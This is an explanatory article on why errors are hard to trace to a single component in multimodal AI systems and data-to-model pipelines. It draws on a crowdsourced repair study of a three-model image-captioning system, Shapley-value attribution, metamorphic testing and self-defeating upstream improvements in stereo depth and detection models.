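# Why Errors Are Hard to Locate in Multimodal AI Systems and Data-to-Model Pipelines

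## Faults, failures and blame in systems of connected models

A multimodal AI system works with more than one kind of input, or modality, such as images, sound and text. It may consist of several connected models or a single model with distinct parts. A data-to-model pipeline is the series of steps that produces a model, in which people and programs collect data, clean and label it, and then train on it in stages. In both settings, a wrong answer usually gives no sign of where the error began. Names for the process of finding the source include blame assignment, troubleshooting and, for teams of language-model agents, failure attribution.

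Engineers defined faults and failures well before they built products from learned models. *Basic Concepts and Taxonomy of Dependable and Secure Computing* (Avižienis, Laprie and colleagues, 2004) defines a failure as the event in which a system's service departs from correct service. A fault is the "adjudged or hypothesized cause" of the bad internal state that leads to a failure, so identifying one is partly a judgment made after investigation. Put more simply, a fault is a defect in one part (a model, a dataset, a reward used in training, a piece of server code), and a failure is a wrong or poor output of the whole system. A component is a part with its own input and output, and an interface is what one component passes to the next. Each component is itself a smaller system with its own components, down to the level where the analyst decides to stop looking inside.

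A fault can remain in a system for years without effect because no input triggers it. Even when one does, the bad value it produces may disappear because a later step overwrites it or a second source of the same information compensates for it. If the bad value reaches the output of component A, then A has failed, and for component B, which takes A's output as its input, that failure is an external fault. Avižienis and colleagues add that system failures often turn out, on later examination, to stem from several faults present at once. They were writing about computing systems in general, but their remark also describes most of the trouble with connected models.

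### Chains and vision-language models

In a chain, each model's output is the next model's input. *On Human Intellect and Machine Failures* (Nushi, Kamar and colleagues, 2017) examines an image-captioning system with three models in a row. Chains can also branch and grow much larger. *Feature Interactions on Steroids* (Kästner, Kang and Apel, 2021) cites Apollo, Baidu's self-driving system, which has 18 learned models.

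The other structure is the vision-language model (VLM), which takes an image and some text and answers in text. According to *BtsPruner* (2026), most large VLMs have an image encoder, a connector (also called a projector or merger) and a language model. *LatentLens* (Krojer, Nayak and colleagues, 2026) describes how these parts work together. The encoder turns the image into a sequence of vectors, roughly one per patch. The connector maps each of these to a new vector with the same number of dimensions as the language model's word vectors. The language model converts the question into word vectors, the system joins the two sequences end to end, and the language model processes the result in one pass, with the text positions drawing on the image positions. The connector can be as simple as a single linear layer. In the simplest training recipe, developers freeze the encoder and the language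 model and train only the connector, on images with captions.

Actual products don't divide into three components as neatly as the simple description suggests. *Qwen3-VL Technical Report* (Qwen Team, 2025) describes an encoder, a connector and a language model, but the system also takes features from three intermediate levels of the encoder and adds them inside the first three layers of the language model. Image information therefore enters the language model at four places, and any division between "seeing" and "answering" has to account for all four.

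### Three meanings of "what caused the error?"

Suppose a company runs scanned invoices through two models. The first, the reader, transcribes each scan, and the second, the writer, drafts a payment summary from the transcript. On one invoice, the reader misreads 1,700 as 1,100. The writer copies 1,100 into the summary, even though that figure is inconsistent with the printed total, which the reader transcribed correctly.

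Somebody who asks what caused the error may want to know where the fault entered, which was in the reader. They may instead want to know which part could have stopped it. The writer could have, because the correct total was in its input. Or they may want to know which repair would help most, which can't be determined from this invoice alone. It might be a better reader or an arithmetic check in the writer, but neither will help much if most of the company's bad summaries come from handwritten notes in the margin.

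Researchers do not always specify which of these they are trying to identify. *A Mechanistic Study of Automated Failure Attribution in LLM-based Agentic Systems* (2026) defines failure attribution as identifying the earliest step that caused the final output to fail, which is close to finding where the fault entered. Nushi and colleagues separate "how does the system fail?" from "how to improve the system?", and argue that studying the current system is not enough to plan improvements.

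In conventional software, the part whose output is wrong for its input is usually also the part to blame and the part to repair. Kästner and colleagues give the example of a tax program with separate parts for computing income, computing deductions and writing the return. A specification determines whether each part's output is right for the input it received. If the deductions are wrong only because the income figure was wrong, the income part is at fault. Repairing it should never make the whole program less correct, though it may expose other bugs. Learned models have no such specification. Nobody can state which caption is correct for every possible image, and developers expect some wrong outputs even from a model they regard as good. Kästner and colleagues concede that most ordinary software has only informal specifications, or none in writing. Engineers can still, in principle, supply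 one when a dispute comes up, whereas they may not even agree on what a caption or summary should contain.

### Why a repair needs a rerun

The log of a failed run records what the writing model did with the text it received. But which repair would help depends on what the model would have done with better text, which no log records because it never happened.

Logs do have some use. *Asking Questions the Right Way* (2026) describes a chain of eight language-model agents and acknowledges that no outcome for users can be traced to a particular agent. It instead offers log evidence for three of the eight. For example, the retrieving agent returned a steady number of items across four unrelated subjects. This is evidence that the agent ran consistently, but it does not show whether a better retriever would have improved anything for the user.

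In a component fix, someone replaces one component's output with a corrected version, reruns everything downstream and compares the new final results with the original ones. Nushi and colleagues paid crowd workers to write the corrections, so they could learn whether a better model was worth building before they built it.

*Verify Claims, Not Scores* (2026) reports replacements of this kind in a modular investment system, using stand-ins that supply true information. A replacement that recovers lost value identifies a bottleneck, but one that recovers nothing shows very little, because a later module that ignores its input will hide any improvement upstream. The study records such results as "unresolved". Single repairs can also mislead in the other direction, as a small example shows.

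### Two systems with the same shares

A hypothetical system with two components, A and B, succeeds on 60% of its inputs. In the first version, fixing either component alone doesn't help, but fixing both raises the success rate to 90%. In the second version, fixing either component alone raises it to 90%, and fixing the other as well adds nothing.

| Components fixed | Version one | Version two |
|---|---|---|
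| None | 60% | 60% |
| A only | 60% | 90% |
| B only | 60% | 90% |
| A and B | 90% | 90% |

The invoice models could produce either pattern. In the first version, the reader drops the last line of the page on 30% of invoices, and the writer ignores last lines anyway. Repairing only one of them doesn't help, because the writer would either ignore the line or never receive it. In the second version, the reader gets a figure wrong on 30% of invoices and the writer fails to check it against the total, so repairing either one corrects the summary. The remaining 10% fail for some unrelated reason. Before any repair, the two versions have the same success rate, and both components are at fault on the same share of inputs.

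An engineer who tries one repair at a time on version one will conclude that neither component matters. On version two, the same engineer will credit each component with 30 points, for a total of 60, although only 30 can be gained.

A common remedy is the Shapley value, which comes from game theory, where it divides a joint payoff among players. Let $N$ be the set of all $n$ parts and $v(S)$ the success rate when the parts in $S$ are fixed. The share of part $i$ is

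$$\phi_i=\sum_{S\subseteq N\setminus\{i\}}\frac{|S|!\,(n-|S|-1)!}{n!}\,\bigl[v(S\cup\{i\})-v(S)\bigr]$$

The term in brackets is the gain from fixing part $i$ once the parts in $S$ are already fixed. The fraction is the proportion of repair orders in which exactly the parts in $S$ come before $i$. So the Shapley value is the average gain from fixing part $i$ over all possible repair orders.

With two parts there are only two orders, A first or B first. For component A this gives:

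- Version one: ½ × (60 − 60) + ½ × (90 − 60) = 15 points.
- Version two: ½ × (90 − 60) + ½ × (90 − 90) = 15 points.

By symmetry, component B also gets 15 points in each version, so the shares add up to the 30 points that a full repair brings. The shares are the same in both versions, but an engineer who can afford only one repair gains nothing in version one and 30 points in version two. The shares would also be 15 and 15 if each repair added 15 points regardless of the other.

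The missing information is the interaction, which is the gain from making both repairs together minus the sum of the gains from making each alone. It is +30 in version one, −30 in version two and zero where the repairs are independent. *Verify Claims, Not Scores* reports interaction indices beside its Shapley values for a similar reason. Its experiment tests all eight on/off combinations of three channels between two modules, and some of the repairs work only when made together.

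Other work on agents relies on the shares alone. *Causal Agent Replay* (2026) considers a failure that occurs only if two steps both go wrong, which is version two described in terms of failure. Each step looks fully responsible if the other stays bad, but irrelevant if the other is rerun. The paper treats the Shapley value, which splits the blame equally, as the resolution. This seems a fair way to divide blame, but the split is also equal when either step going wrong is enough to cause the failure, and in that case repairing only one of two bad steps does not help.

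The values can still be useful. *Understanding and Optimizing Agentic Workflows via Shapley value* (2025) found that agents built from high-scoring modules performed better. *More Is Not Always Better* (2026) covers all 32 combinations of five agent components and gives the planning component a negative value on two test sets. On one of them, a set of mathematics problems, the agent was 24% accurate with all five components and 43% accurate with the best combination of three. But the number of combinations doubles with each added component, so twenty components would require over a million, and people then have to estimate the values from a sample.

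*Interpreting DeepStack-Style Vision-Language Models* (Du, Nian et al., 2026) reports something close to the two-part test on real VLMs. In these models, image features enter the language model at its input and again at deeper layers, as in Qwen3-VL. The researchers degraded the image at both kinds of entry, then restored clean features only at the deeper ones. Given the same blurred pictures of striped shapes, the 8-billion-parameter and 32-billion-parameter versions of Qwen3-VL each lost 50 points of accuracy. Restoring the deeper features recovered 48 points in the larger model and 8 in the smaller, and the 8 may well be noise. DeepStack, the model that introduced the design, came close to version two on questions about the attributes of objects. It lost 29 points when both entries were degraded and at most 4 when only one was.

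The stripe result comes from 32 picture templates, so the exact figures could change, but a 40-point gap is large. Two models with the same design failed equally on the same inputs, yet the same repair worked on only one of them. In normal use, both entries carry the same intact image, so correct answers don't reveal the difference.

### "Changing anything changes everything"

Sculley, Holt and colleagues (2015), a group of Google engineers, gave an early general statement of the problem in *Hidden Technical Debt in Machine Learning Systems*, a paper about maintenance costs. They used the term entanglement for what they saw in live systems. When a model uses many input signals, a shift in the distribution of one signal's values may change the weight the model puts on all the others. Adding or removing a signal can have the same effect, as can changing the learning settings, sampling method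 or choice of data. They called this the CACE principle, for "Changing Anything Changes Everything", and concluded that nobody can make an improvement in isolation.

Taken literally, that is too strong, since an isolated repair works in version two above. The paper also argues from experience and reports no experiments. But it covers the way models in practice adapt to defects in other components, which the two-component example leaves out because everything except the repaired part stayed the same. Sculley and colleagues give the example of an input signal with a calibration error. The model that uses the signal has probably fitted itself to the error, so a silent correction upstream has sudden effects downstream. Stacking one correcting model on another can lead to what the paper calls an improvement deadlock, in which making any single component more accurate harms the system.

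This also means that fixing one component estimates only the repair's immediate effect, while the rest of the system is still adapted to the old component. The effect could be larger or smaller after retraining.

### Unreadable interfaces and past training

Nushi and colleagues state that their method requires components with clearly defined inputs and outputs, and that people must be able to read what passes between them. A person can then remove a wrong word from a list and rerun the rest of the chain. In a VLM, the language model receives the encoder's output as hundreds of vectors, each a long row of numbers that a person cannot read like a list of words.

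Researchers can partly translate the image vectors inside a VLM into text. Krojer and colleagues matched vectors from 15 VLMs to the nearest text representations in a store built from about three million captions. They found 68% of the image vectors interpretable by this method, compared with 32% and 24% by two older tools. The standard was lenient, because the language model acting as judge passed a vector if at least one of its five nearest descriptions fitted the image, even if the thing described was elsewhere in the picture. The descriptions therefore give a reader a rough idea of what a vector is about. Correcting a vector is harder, because a person cannot write down the numbers it should have contained. Du and colleagues instead ran a second version of the image through the encoder and transplanted the resulting features, which works when the experimenter knows what the right image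 would be.

The cause may also lie outside the running system. The *Qwen3-VL Technical Report* lists four stages of pretraining, followed by fine-tuning on worked reasoning, imitation of stronger models, and reinforcement learning. Older models prepared much of the data. A version of Qwen2.5-VL, the previous generation, rewrote image captions and helped to label 30 million samples of text in images without human annotation. If the older model regularly misdescribed some kind of object, the newer one could have learnt the mistake from those captions. The older model is not part of the product when the failure occurs, so an engineer has no output from it to correct. A full rerun would mean repeating the training, and pretraining Qwen3-VL alone took about 2.2 trillion tokens of text and image data.

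## An image-captioning system with three models in a row

In 2016, Nushi and colleagues paid people to repair, one at a time, the three models in a captioning system that was already in real-world use. Fang, Deng and colleagues had built the system at Microsoft Research and described it in *From Captions to Visual Concepts and Back* (2014). A developer today would probably use a single VLM, but the older design is easier to study because a person can read most of what one model passes to the next.

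### What each model receives and passes on

The first model, the visual detector, takes an image and returns a list of words with a score for each. Its vocabulary is the 1,000 most common words in the training captions, so it includes verbs and adjectives as well as nouns. Fang and colleagues trained it on captioned images, without anyone marking where in the picture each thing was. The detector therefore scores many overlapping regions and combines the results. If $p_j^w$ is the probability that region $j$ shows word $w$, the probability for the whole image is

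$$p^w = 1-\prod_j \bigl(1-p_j^w\bigr)$$

This is the probability that at least one region shows the thing, assuming the regions are independent. The grid has 12 × 12 regions, so a probability of 0.6% in each gives 58% for the whole image. A word can therefore get a middling score even when no region looks much like the thing it names.

The language model receives the word list but not the image. It builds sentences one word at a time, and the probability of each word depends on the words before it and on the detected words not yet used. Fang and colleagues included the unused words to make the model more likely to mention everything on the list. The model also learned from over 400,000 captions which words usually go together, for example that "horse" is more likely to come before "running" than before "talking". It passes on the 500 most likely captions, each with a likelihood score.

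The reranker picks one of those captions as the output. It scores each caption with a weighted sum of features, including the caption's likelihood, its length, the number of detected objects it mentions and its similarity to the image. Fang and colleagues tuned the weights on lists of captions that the language model had written for a validation set. So although the team trained the models separately, the reranker's weights suit this particular language model and, through it, this particular detector.

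### A blender on a cake

The system captioned a picture with no blender in it "A blender sitting on top of a cake". The error passed through all three models. The detector listed "blender" with a score of only 0.57. The language model, given "blender", "on" and "cake" among its words, wrote a sentence describing an unlikely scene. Kästner and colleagues, who later used the same example, note that this sentence ranked only 108th among the 500 candidates. The reranker, which did have access to the image, moved it to first place.

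Nushi and colleagues call this entanglement, meaning that each model is partly responsible for the final error, and they consider it impossible to separate the contributions. That seems right if one looks only at the record of the run. Deleting "blender" from the list and rerunning the system would at least show whether the bad caption disappears. The new caption might not be good either, since Kästner and colleagues found none of the top-scored sentences for this image particularly good.

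### A correct word list and a worse caption

A second image shows a teddy bear wearing glasses, with a keyboard. The detector's list contained one wrong word, "computer". The correction removed it and gave the correct words full scores.

| Word | Detector's score | Corrected score |
|---|---|---|
| teddy | 0.92 | 1.0 |
| computer | 0.91 | removed |
| bear | 0.90 | 1.0 |
| wearing | 0.87 | 1.0 |
| keyboard | 0.84 | 1.0 |
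| glasses | 0.63 | 1.0 |

With the original list, the system wrote "A teddy bear sitting on top of a computer", which is wrong about the computer but otherwise close. With the corrected list, it described "a person wearing glasses" holding a teddy bear on top of a keyboard, although there is no person in the picture. This is a non-monotonic error, in which correcting one component makes the final output worse.

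Nushi and colleagues explain that the language model gave a low probability to a teddy bear wearing glasses, and so produced a sentence in which a person wears them. Kästner and colleagues are more cautious about the cause, but they also suspect that the higher score for "glasses" brought a sentence with glasses to the top. This is plausible because a word's score enters the language model's calculation directly, and the model favours sentences that use all the words on the list. The first caption had left out "wearing" and "glasses", which did no harm.

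### People as stand-ins for better models

To find out how common such cases were, and which model was worth improving, Nushi and colleagues randomly selected 1,000 images from the validation set of COCO, a public collection of captioned photographs. Workers on Amazon Mechanical Turk, a marketplace for small paid tasks, first rated the system's existing captions for accuracy, detail, language, common sense and overall quality. The researchers gave no instructions for the overall rating, to avoid influencing which qualities the raters cared about most. They counted a caption as satisfactory if most of its raters gave it 4 or 5 out of 5 overall.

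Workers then supplied the corrections for the component fixes and rated the captions from the reruns. The correction task was different for each component:

- For the detector, workers looked at the image and its word list, and added or removed objects (nouns) or activities (verbs). The new list went to the language model, with the level of agreement among workers as the scores.
- For the language model, workers marked captions that made no sense or were not fluent. They did not have the image, because the language model does not have it either. The researchers deleted the marked captions before the reranker's turn.
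- For the reranker, workers looked at the image and the ten captions that the reranker had scored highest, in random order, and chose up to three. The caption with the most votes became the output.

Workers had to repair the three components in order, because correcting the word list leads to new captions, which then need checking too. The complete workflow cost $1,850: $900 for the language model, $450 for the detector, $250 for the reranker and $250 for rating the results. The language model cost the most because workers had up to 10,000 captions to check. Some of that work was reusable, since the system often writes the same sentences. The problems workers marked on the 1,000 images were enough to rule out 16.1% of the top captions across the full validation set of 40,504 images.

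The method needs separable components, readable interfaces, and a chain that has no loops, though it may branch. Nushi and colleagues suggest that if a system's components don't qualify, a designer can draw new boundaries where the data are readable, but this is little help with a VLM, because the vectors inside it aren't readable. They also checked the method on paper against a question-answering system and an email-based reminder service, and found it compatible with both.

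### What each repair was worth

| Repaired component | Satisfactory captions | Gain in points |
|---|---|---|
| None | 57.8% | – |
| Detector | 68.0% | 10.2 |
| Language model | 59.3% | 1.5 |
| Reranker | 73.6% | 15.8 |
| All three | 86.9% | 29.1 |

Nushi and colleagues mostly quote these gains relative to the starting value, as 18%, 3%, 27% and 50%. The system's designers had assumed that the detector was the component to improve, and the result for the reranker surprised them. Workers replaced the reranker's top caption for 76.9% of the images, and for 46.1% of them no worker chose the original.

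For 19.2% of the images, however, most workers found no suitable caption among the ten, so better reranking alone could not have helped with those. The complete repair reached 86.9%, more than the remaining 80.8%. If the workers who chose captions and those who rated them had similar standards, the repairs earlier in the chain must have supplied good captions for at least some of the images that had none.

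The repairs differed in strength, so the gains are not a fair comparison of the three models. For the reranker's repair, people who could see the picture chose the final caption, which is close to the best possible reranking. The language model's repair only deleted captions from the reranker's top ten and could not add a missing one. For one image, "horse" was on both the original and the corrected word list, but the scene was unusual and none of the generated sentences described it. The 1.5-point gain therefore measures only the effect of filtering the language model's output, and a language model that wrote better sentences might have brought a much larger gain. Consistent with this, Nushi and colleagues recommend improving the reranker first and combining any work on the detector with a more capable language model.

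Non-monotonic errors also appear in the detector's average results. Correcting only the objects raised the share of satisfactory captions to 69.1%, more than the 68.0% from correcting objects and activities together. Correcting only the activities lowered the share slightly from its uncorrected level, to 57.1%. Nushi and colleagues attribute this to the language model, which often failed to build a sensible sentence around a corrected verb and wrote captions such as "A woman holding an office".

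With 1,000 images, differences of about one point could be chance. But when workers corrected the activities, the raters' common-sense score also fell, from 0.957 to 0.940, and CIDEr fell from 0.974 to 0.948. CIDEr automatically measures how closely a caption matches captions written by people. All these scores come from the same images, so they aren't independent confirmation, but they make chance a less likely explanation. A team that spent its budget on detecting activities would probably not have improved the final captions.

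Removing wrong words from the detector's output raised the satisfactory share to 66.8%, compared with 58.5% for adding missing words. Most of the detector's mistakes were false detections, which the developers could already reduce by raising the estimated precision a word needs to be passed on. Raising this threshold would also remove some correct words, which the workers' corrections did not do, so the gain would be smaller.

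### Why the averages look almost additive

The three single gains add up to 10.2 + 1.5 + 15.8 = 27.5 points, only 1.6 less than the 29.1 points gained from the complete repair. The examples of the blender, the teddy bear and the captions with impossible activities suggest that the three models' failures are connected, and that the value of repairing one model depends on what happens to the other two. This is hard to see from the averages alone, because the single gains add up to nearly the full gain, as they would if the models failed more or less independently.

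Both can be true because opposite kinds of entanglement cancel out in an average. In the two-component example from the introduction, version one improved only when both components were fixed, and in version two either repair was enough. Suppose that half of a system's inputs behave like version one and the other half like version two:

| Components fixed | Version one | Version two | Half of each |
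|---|---|---|---|
| None | 60% | 60% | 60% |
| A only | 60% | 90% | 75% |
| B only | 60% | 90% | 75% |
| A and B | 90% | 90% | 90% |

In the mixed system, each repair alone adds 15 points and both together add 30, so the average gains are additive. But on every input where repairs can correct the output, the effect of repairing A depends on whether B has been repaired.

Overall scores can also hide harm. If a repair fixes 110 captions out of 1,000 and spoils 100, the share of satisfactory captions rises by only one percentage point. The activity corrections probably had a similar mix of effects. Nushi and colleagues found images on which these corrections improved the caption, but the overall share of satisfactory captions still fell. They also report that some repairs, such as those to the detector, made captions slightly worse on average when the original captions were satisfactory.

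We can't tell from the published results how much cancelling there was. Nushi and colleagues write that detecting entanglement requires running different combinations of repairs, but they report results only for each single repair and for all three together. Without results for the three pairs (detector and language model, detector and reranker, language model and reranker), nobody can work out Shapley values for the three models or tell which two are entangled. The 1.6 points may not mean much anyway, since each share has a standard error of 1.1 to 1.6 points on 1,000 images.

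The averages may be good enough for deciding where to spend a budget, and here they corrected a wrong assumption by the designers. But they can't explain an individual bad caption, and a developer can't use them to predict whether a planned improvement will spoil captions that people are happy with now. To find that out, the developer has to compare captions for the same images before and after the improvement, and count the fixed and spoiled captions separately. A follow-up, *Towards Accountable AI* (2018), also argues that single scores hide important shortcomings. It presents Pandora, a set of tools that describe the conditions under which a system fails, in terms of both the input's content and the system's components, and tests them on a captioning pipeline.

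### Would perfect components settle the blame?

All three models are imperfect, which makes blame unclear, but Kästner and colleagues see the missing specification as the deeper problem. Their test for ordinary software is whether a component's output is right for its input, and it doesn't help find the component responsible for the bad teddy bear caption. After the correction, the word list was as accurate as people could make it, and the language model did its task by writing a plausible sentence from those words. It did invent a person, but no rule forbids that, and Kästner and colleagues regard invented objects as perfectly acceptable if they make a caption more plausible. The ability to depart from the list also helps the system cope with the detector's mistakes.

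The missing rule could be, for instance, that captions may mention only things on the list. The language model would then be at fault for the person with the glasses. But it would be equally at fault whenever it correctly supplied an object that the detector had missed, and it would not be at fault for the blender, which was on the list. A different rule would assign fault differently. Choosing a rule means deciding how the models should divide the work, which the designers never had to do because they trained each model on examples.

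There is also no agreed standard for judging the final caption. Fang and colleagues tuned the reranker's weights with BLEU, an automatic score that counts the word sequences a caption shares with captions written by people. On the COCO test server, their system's captions had a BLEU score of 29.1%, compared with 21.7% for human captions. But people judged the system's captions to be as good as or better than human ones only 34% of the time. A reranker with the best possible BLEU score could therefore choose captions that people dislike, and whether that is a fault in the reranker depends on the standard used.

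Measuring each model's accuracy doesn't fill the gap either. Accuracy is an average over test inputs, and Kästner and colleagues point out that it does not combine across components as correctness does. If every part of a program is correct for every input, the whole program should be correct too. But an engineer who knows how often a detector is wrong still can't tell how often the captions will be wrong, because that depends on which words the detector gets wrong and what the next two models do with them.

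Kästner and colleagues acknowledge that specifications don't always solve the problem. Their example is two plug-ins for the blogging software WordPress. One replaces the code "[:weather:]" with a weather report, and the other turns ":]" into a smiley. Each works as described, but if the smiley plug-in runs first, it destroys the weather code. Engineers call such problems feature interactions and have dealt with them since the telephone systems of the 1990s. They test the whole system as well as its parts, limit how components can affect one another, and add rules for resolving conflicts. In a self-driving car, for example, the cruise control and the emergency brake may request different speeds, and a simple rule picks the lower one.

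In the captioning system, the reranker plays a similar role, but it learns its rule in training. Kästner and colleagues suggest that it could learn, for instance, to give low scores to captions that mention people, if the detector and the language model often go wrong together on people. This would improve the captions, but the reranker would then depend on the other two models' mistakes and might need retraining once somebody corrected them. This is only a hypothesis, and neither study checked whether the actual reranker had learned such a rule.

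### Replacing the crowdworkers with rules

Even without a full specification, developers can often say how a model's output should react to a change in its input. For example, adding artificial fog to a photograph should not make an object detector find new objects in it. Software testers call such a rule a metamorphic relation, and they can check it without knowing the correct output. *SETA* (Chowdhury and D'Souza, 2026) uses these rules to automate a search for weak components in chains of neural networks.

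Their framework first runs the system on an ordinary input and records what each component receives and produces, and which components it activates next. It then repeats the run with an altered version of the input and compares the two records component by component. A component deviates if it breaks any of its rules, and a run counts as a failure if at least one component deviates. Over many inputs and alterations, the framework computes for each component $i$

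$$\mathrm{FC}_i=\frac{\text{failed runs in which } i \text{ deviates}}{\text{all failed runs}},\qquad \alpha_i=\frac{\mathrm{FC}_i}{\sum_j \mathrm{FC}_j}$$

The first value is the component's failure contribution, and the second is its share of the total. People still have to write the rules, but nobody has to correct outputs or rate results.

The main test was a vision system for railway maintenance vehicles, in which an object detector passes signs and signals to five specialised classifiers. Chowdhury and D'Souza altered railway photographs with simulated weather, blur and noise. The detector had the highest score under all ten reported alterations, including 0.50 for brightness changes and 0.45 for fog. The classifiers for speed signs and main signals scored lower, and the other three never ran. The formula for $\alpha_i$ requires the scores for each alteration to add up to 1, but the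 published scores do not, so it is safer to read them as a ranking than as shares of blame.

A second test used three image classifiers working side by side. The framework used the deviations to estimate each classifier's accuracy to within two percentage points. It estimated 81.33% for one whose real accuracy was 80.00%. Chowdhury and D'Souza used the estimates to identify this classifier as the weakest, but their own figures show that another was slightly worse, with an estimate of 81.74% and a real accuracy of 79.84%. The gap is tiny, but the mistake shows that the estimates can't separate components of similar quality. The test also provides little evidence about errors that travel along a chain, because the three classifiers don't feed one another. The third test, on text recognition, measured how stable the recognised text was when the images were altered. On average, the text stayed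 within the permitted difference for 61% of the alterations.

Chowdhury and D'Souza state that their scores are correlational and that a high score does not prove that a component is responsible. One reason for caution is that if fog makes the detector miss a speed sign, the speed-sign classifier doesn't run, but the framework also adds a deviation to the classifier's count. A component fix would distinguish the detector's errors from the classifier's by giving the classifier the missing sign and checking whether the classifier reads it correctly.

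The framework also measures stability, not correctness. It uses the output for the unaltered image as its reference, so it misses mistakes that occur in both runs. If the captioning detector listed "blender" for the cake both with and without fog, the framework would find no rule violation.

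## When improving one model makes the next one worse

The language model in the captioning system had never trained on corrected word lists, but retraining it on them may not prevent failures like the teddy bear caption. *Fixes That Fail* (Wu, Guo and colleagues, 2021) shows that a team can improve an upstream model, retrain every model that uses its output, and still end up with a worse system.

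They call this a self-defeating improvement. Each model has its own fixed test set and its own loss, a number that falls as the model gets better. Suppose engineers replace the upstream model $v$ with $v'$ and then retrain the downstream model $w$ by the same method, which gives $w'$. The improvement is self-defeating if

$$\ell_v(v')\le\ell_v(v)\quad\text{but}\quad \ell_w(w')>\ell_w(w)$$

This assumes that teams train their models separately, so the downstream model's mistakes don't affect the upstream model's training. Wu and colleagues think separate training is often unavoidable in large systems. One model may come from a cloud provider, another may need an update every few hours, and an upstream model may have thousands of dependents whose requirements are hard to weigh against each other.

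### Three parts of the downstream loss

Let $w^*$ be the best possible downstream model, with no restriction on what it receives. Let $w^\dagger$ be the best one that anybody could build on the output of $v$, and $w^\dagger_{\mathcal H}$ the best one of the type the team has chosen, such as a linear classifier. Training produces $w$, which may be worse than all of these. Writing $w\circ v$ for $w$ applied to the output of $v$, and averaging over the data, Wu and colleagues split the avoidable loss into three parts:

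$$\ell_w(w\circ v)-\ell_w(w^*)=\underbrace{\ell_w(w^\dagger\circ v)-\ell_w(w^*)}_{\text{upstream error}}+\underbrace{\ell_w(w^\dagger_{\mathcal H}\circ v)-\ell_w(w^\dagger\circ v)}_{\text{approximation error}}+\underbrace{\ell_w(w\circ v)-\ell_w(w^\dagger_{\mathcal H}\circ v)}_{\text{estimation error}}$$

The intermediate terms cancel, so the sum is exact. If the downstream loss goes up after an update, at least one of the three parts must have gone up.

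A hypothetical example shows how each can happen. A clinic stores vials that spoil when too warm or too cold. Of these, 80% are at 5 °C and good, 10% are spoiled at 12 °C, and 10% are spoiled at −1 °C. An upstream model estimates each vial's temperature, and a downstream model decides which vials to discard. The old upstream model is right about the vials at 5 °C and 12 °C but reports those at −1 °C as 12 °C. This large error is harmless because a single cut-off at 8 °C still catches every spoiled vial.

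| Upstream model | Its mean error | Downstream model | Wrong decisions | Part that rose |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Old | 1.3 °C | One cut-off | 0% | – |
| New, reports warm vials as 5 °C | 0.7 °C | Best possible | 10% | Upstream error |
| New, always right | 0 °C | One cut-off | 10% | Approximation error |
| New, always right | 0 °C | Two cut-offs, no frozen vials in training | 10% | Estimation error |

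The upstream error rises when the new output lacks something the downstream task needs. Warm vials now look the same as good ones, so retraining cannot separate them. Wu and colleagues give two reasons why an upstream test might not reveal this. The two models' losses may penalise different mistakes, or the upstream loss may concentrate on inputs that matter little downstream. For example, an image model that learns to separate cats from dogs could improve by giving all dogs nearly the same representation, which would ruin a downstream model that identifies breeds.

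The approximation error rises when the downstream model receives the information it needs but is the wrong type of model to use it. With correct temperatures, the spoiled vials lie on both sides of the good ones, so one cut-off can't catch both kinds. In the paper's version, the upstream model predicts a position in a plane for each example, and a linear classifier divides the positions into two classes with a straight line. The new predictions are closer to the true positions, where the classes curve around each other more than they did in the old predictions. They are therefore harder to divide with a straight line, and the retrained classifier does worse.

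The estimation error rises when the downstream model can represent the right solution but has too little data to learn it. Fitting two cut-offs requires examples of both kinds of spoiled vial. With six training vials picked at random, there is an 80% chance that at least one kind is missing. With the old upstream model, any one spoiled vial was enough, and the chance of having none was only 26%. Wu and colleagues also use six training examples, with a classifier that can draw curved boundaries. The classifier can represent the best boundary both before and after the update, but that boundary is more complex afterwards, and six examples are too few to learn it.

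A downstream model with two upstream models can also get worse when one of them improves. It may rely on their errors cancelling out, so that correcting one exposes the other. Or the improved model may start to give the same answers as the other upstream model, which leaves the downstream model with one source of information instead of two. Wu and colleagues call this upstream compatibility error. They admit that their illustrated examples may seem contrived, but point out that related targets are common in practice. For example, an advertising system may have one model for clicks and another for purchases, and nobody can purchase without clicking first. Model servers can have a similar problem when a workaround for one bug hides another.

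### Better disparity estimates, worse car detection

Wu and colleagues ran a realistic test on a system like one a self-driving car might have, using KITTI, a public dataset of street scenes. Two cameras side by side each take a picture. The upstream model estimates the disparity of each pixel, which is how far the same point shifts between the two pictures. Depth equals a camera constant divided by disparity, so nearby objects shift more. A fixed formula converts the depths into a three-dimensional cloud of points, and separate downstream models detect cars and pedestrians from the cloud and the pictures.

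The researchers trained two versions of the upstream model, an old one that minimised average depth error and a new one that minimised average disparity error. The upstream test also measured disparity error, and the new version had the lower error (1.21 against 1.28). The researchers then trained two detector designs, Point-RCNN and Frustum PointNet, on each version's output. They scored the detectors by average precision, which measures detection quality from 0 to 100.

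| Detector | 3D boxes, old → new | View from above, old → new |
|---|---|---|
| Cars, Point-RCNN | 39.91 → 38.75 | 50.34 → 49.30 |
| Cars, Frustum PointNet | 33.64 → 32.78 | 43.79 → 42.77 |
| Pedestrians, Point-RCNN | 34.42 → 27.64 | 38.51 → 31.47 |
| Pedestrians, Frustum PointNet | 43.02 → 43.10 | 50.49 → 48.29 |

Seven of the eight scores fell. The paper gives one figure for each combination, without error bars, and all eight comparisons involve the same pair of upstream models. A one-point drop for cars could therefore be partly due to chance, but the seven-point drops for pedestrians are harder to attribute to chance.

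The result for cars follows from the formula for depth, which is a camera constant divided by disparity. If the constant is 400, an object 10 metres away has a disparity of 40 pixels and one 40 metres away has a disparity of 10. If the model underestimates both disparities by one pixel, the upstream test counts the two errors equally, but the estimated depth is 26 centimetres too large for the near object and 4.4 metres too large for the far one.

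| True distance | Disparity error, old | Disparity error, new |
|---|---|---|
| Up to 20 m | 1.32 | 1.21 |
| 20–40 m | 1.11 | 1.20 |
| Over 40 m | 1.12 | 1.20 |
| All | 1.28 | 1.21 |

The new version is better close to the camera and worse further away. (The paper's caption for these figures reverses this, but its text matches the numbers.) The old version's overall error of 1.28 is close to its error at short range, which suggests that about four fifths of the measured pixels are nearby. Most of the cars, however, are further away. The upstream score improved because of pixels that matter little for finding cars, so Wu and colleagues attribute the drop to upstream error.

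The same explanation doesn't work for pedestrians, because the test included only those within 20 metres, where the new version is more accurate. But the detectors had also trained on pedestrians further away, whose point clouds were now noisier. Wu and colleagues suspected that this noise made it harder to learn what a pedestrian looks like at any distance. To check, they removed the distant pedestrians from the training data, and the new version then gave better results in all four comparisons. With 3D boxes, for example, Point-RCNN scored 34.20 instead of 30.53, and Frustum PointNet 46.14 instead of 44.10. The upstream model had therefore improved for this task, but the detectors had been unable to benefit. The experiment doesn't show whether the cause was approximation or estimation error.

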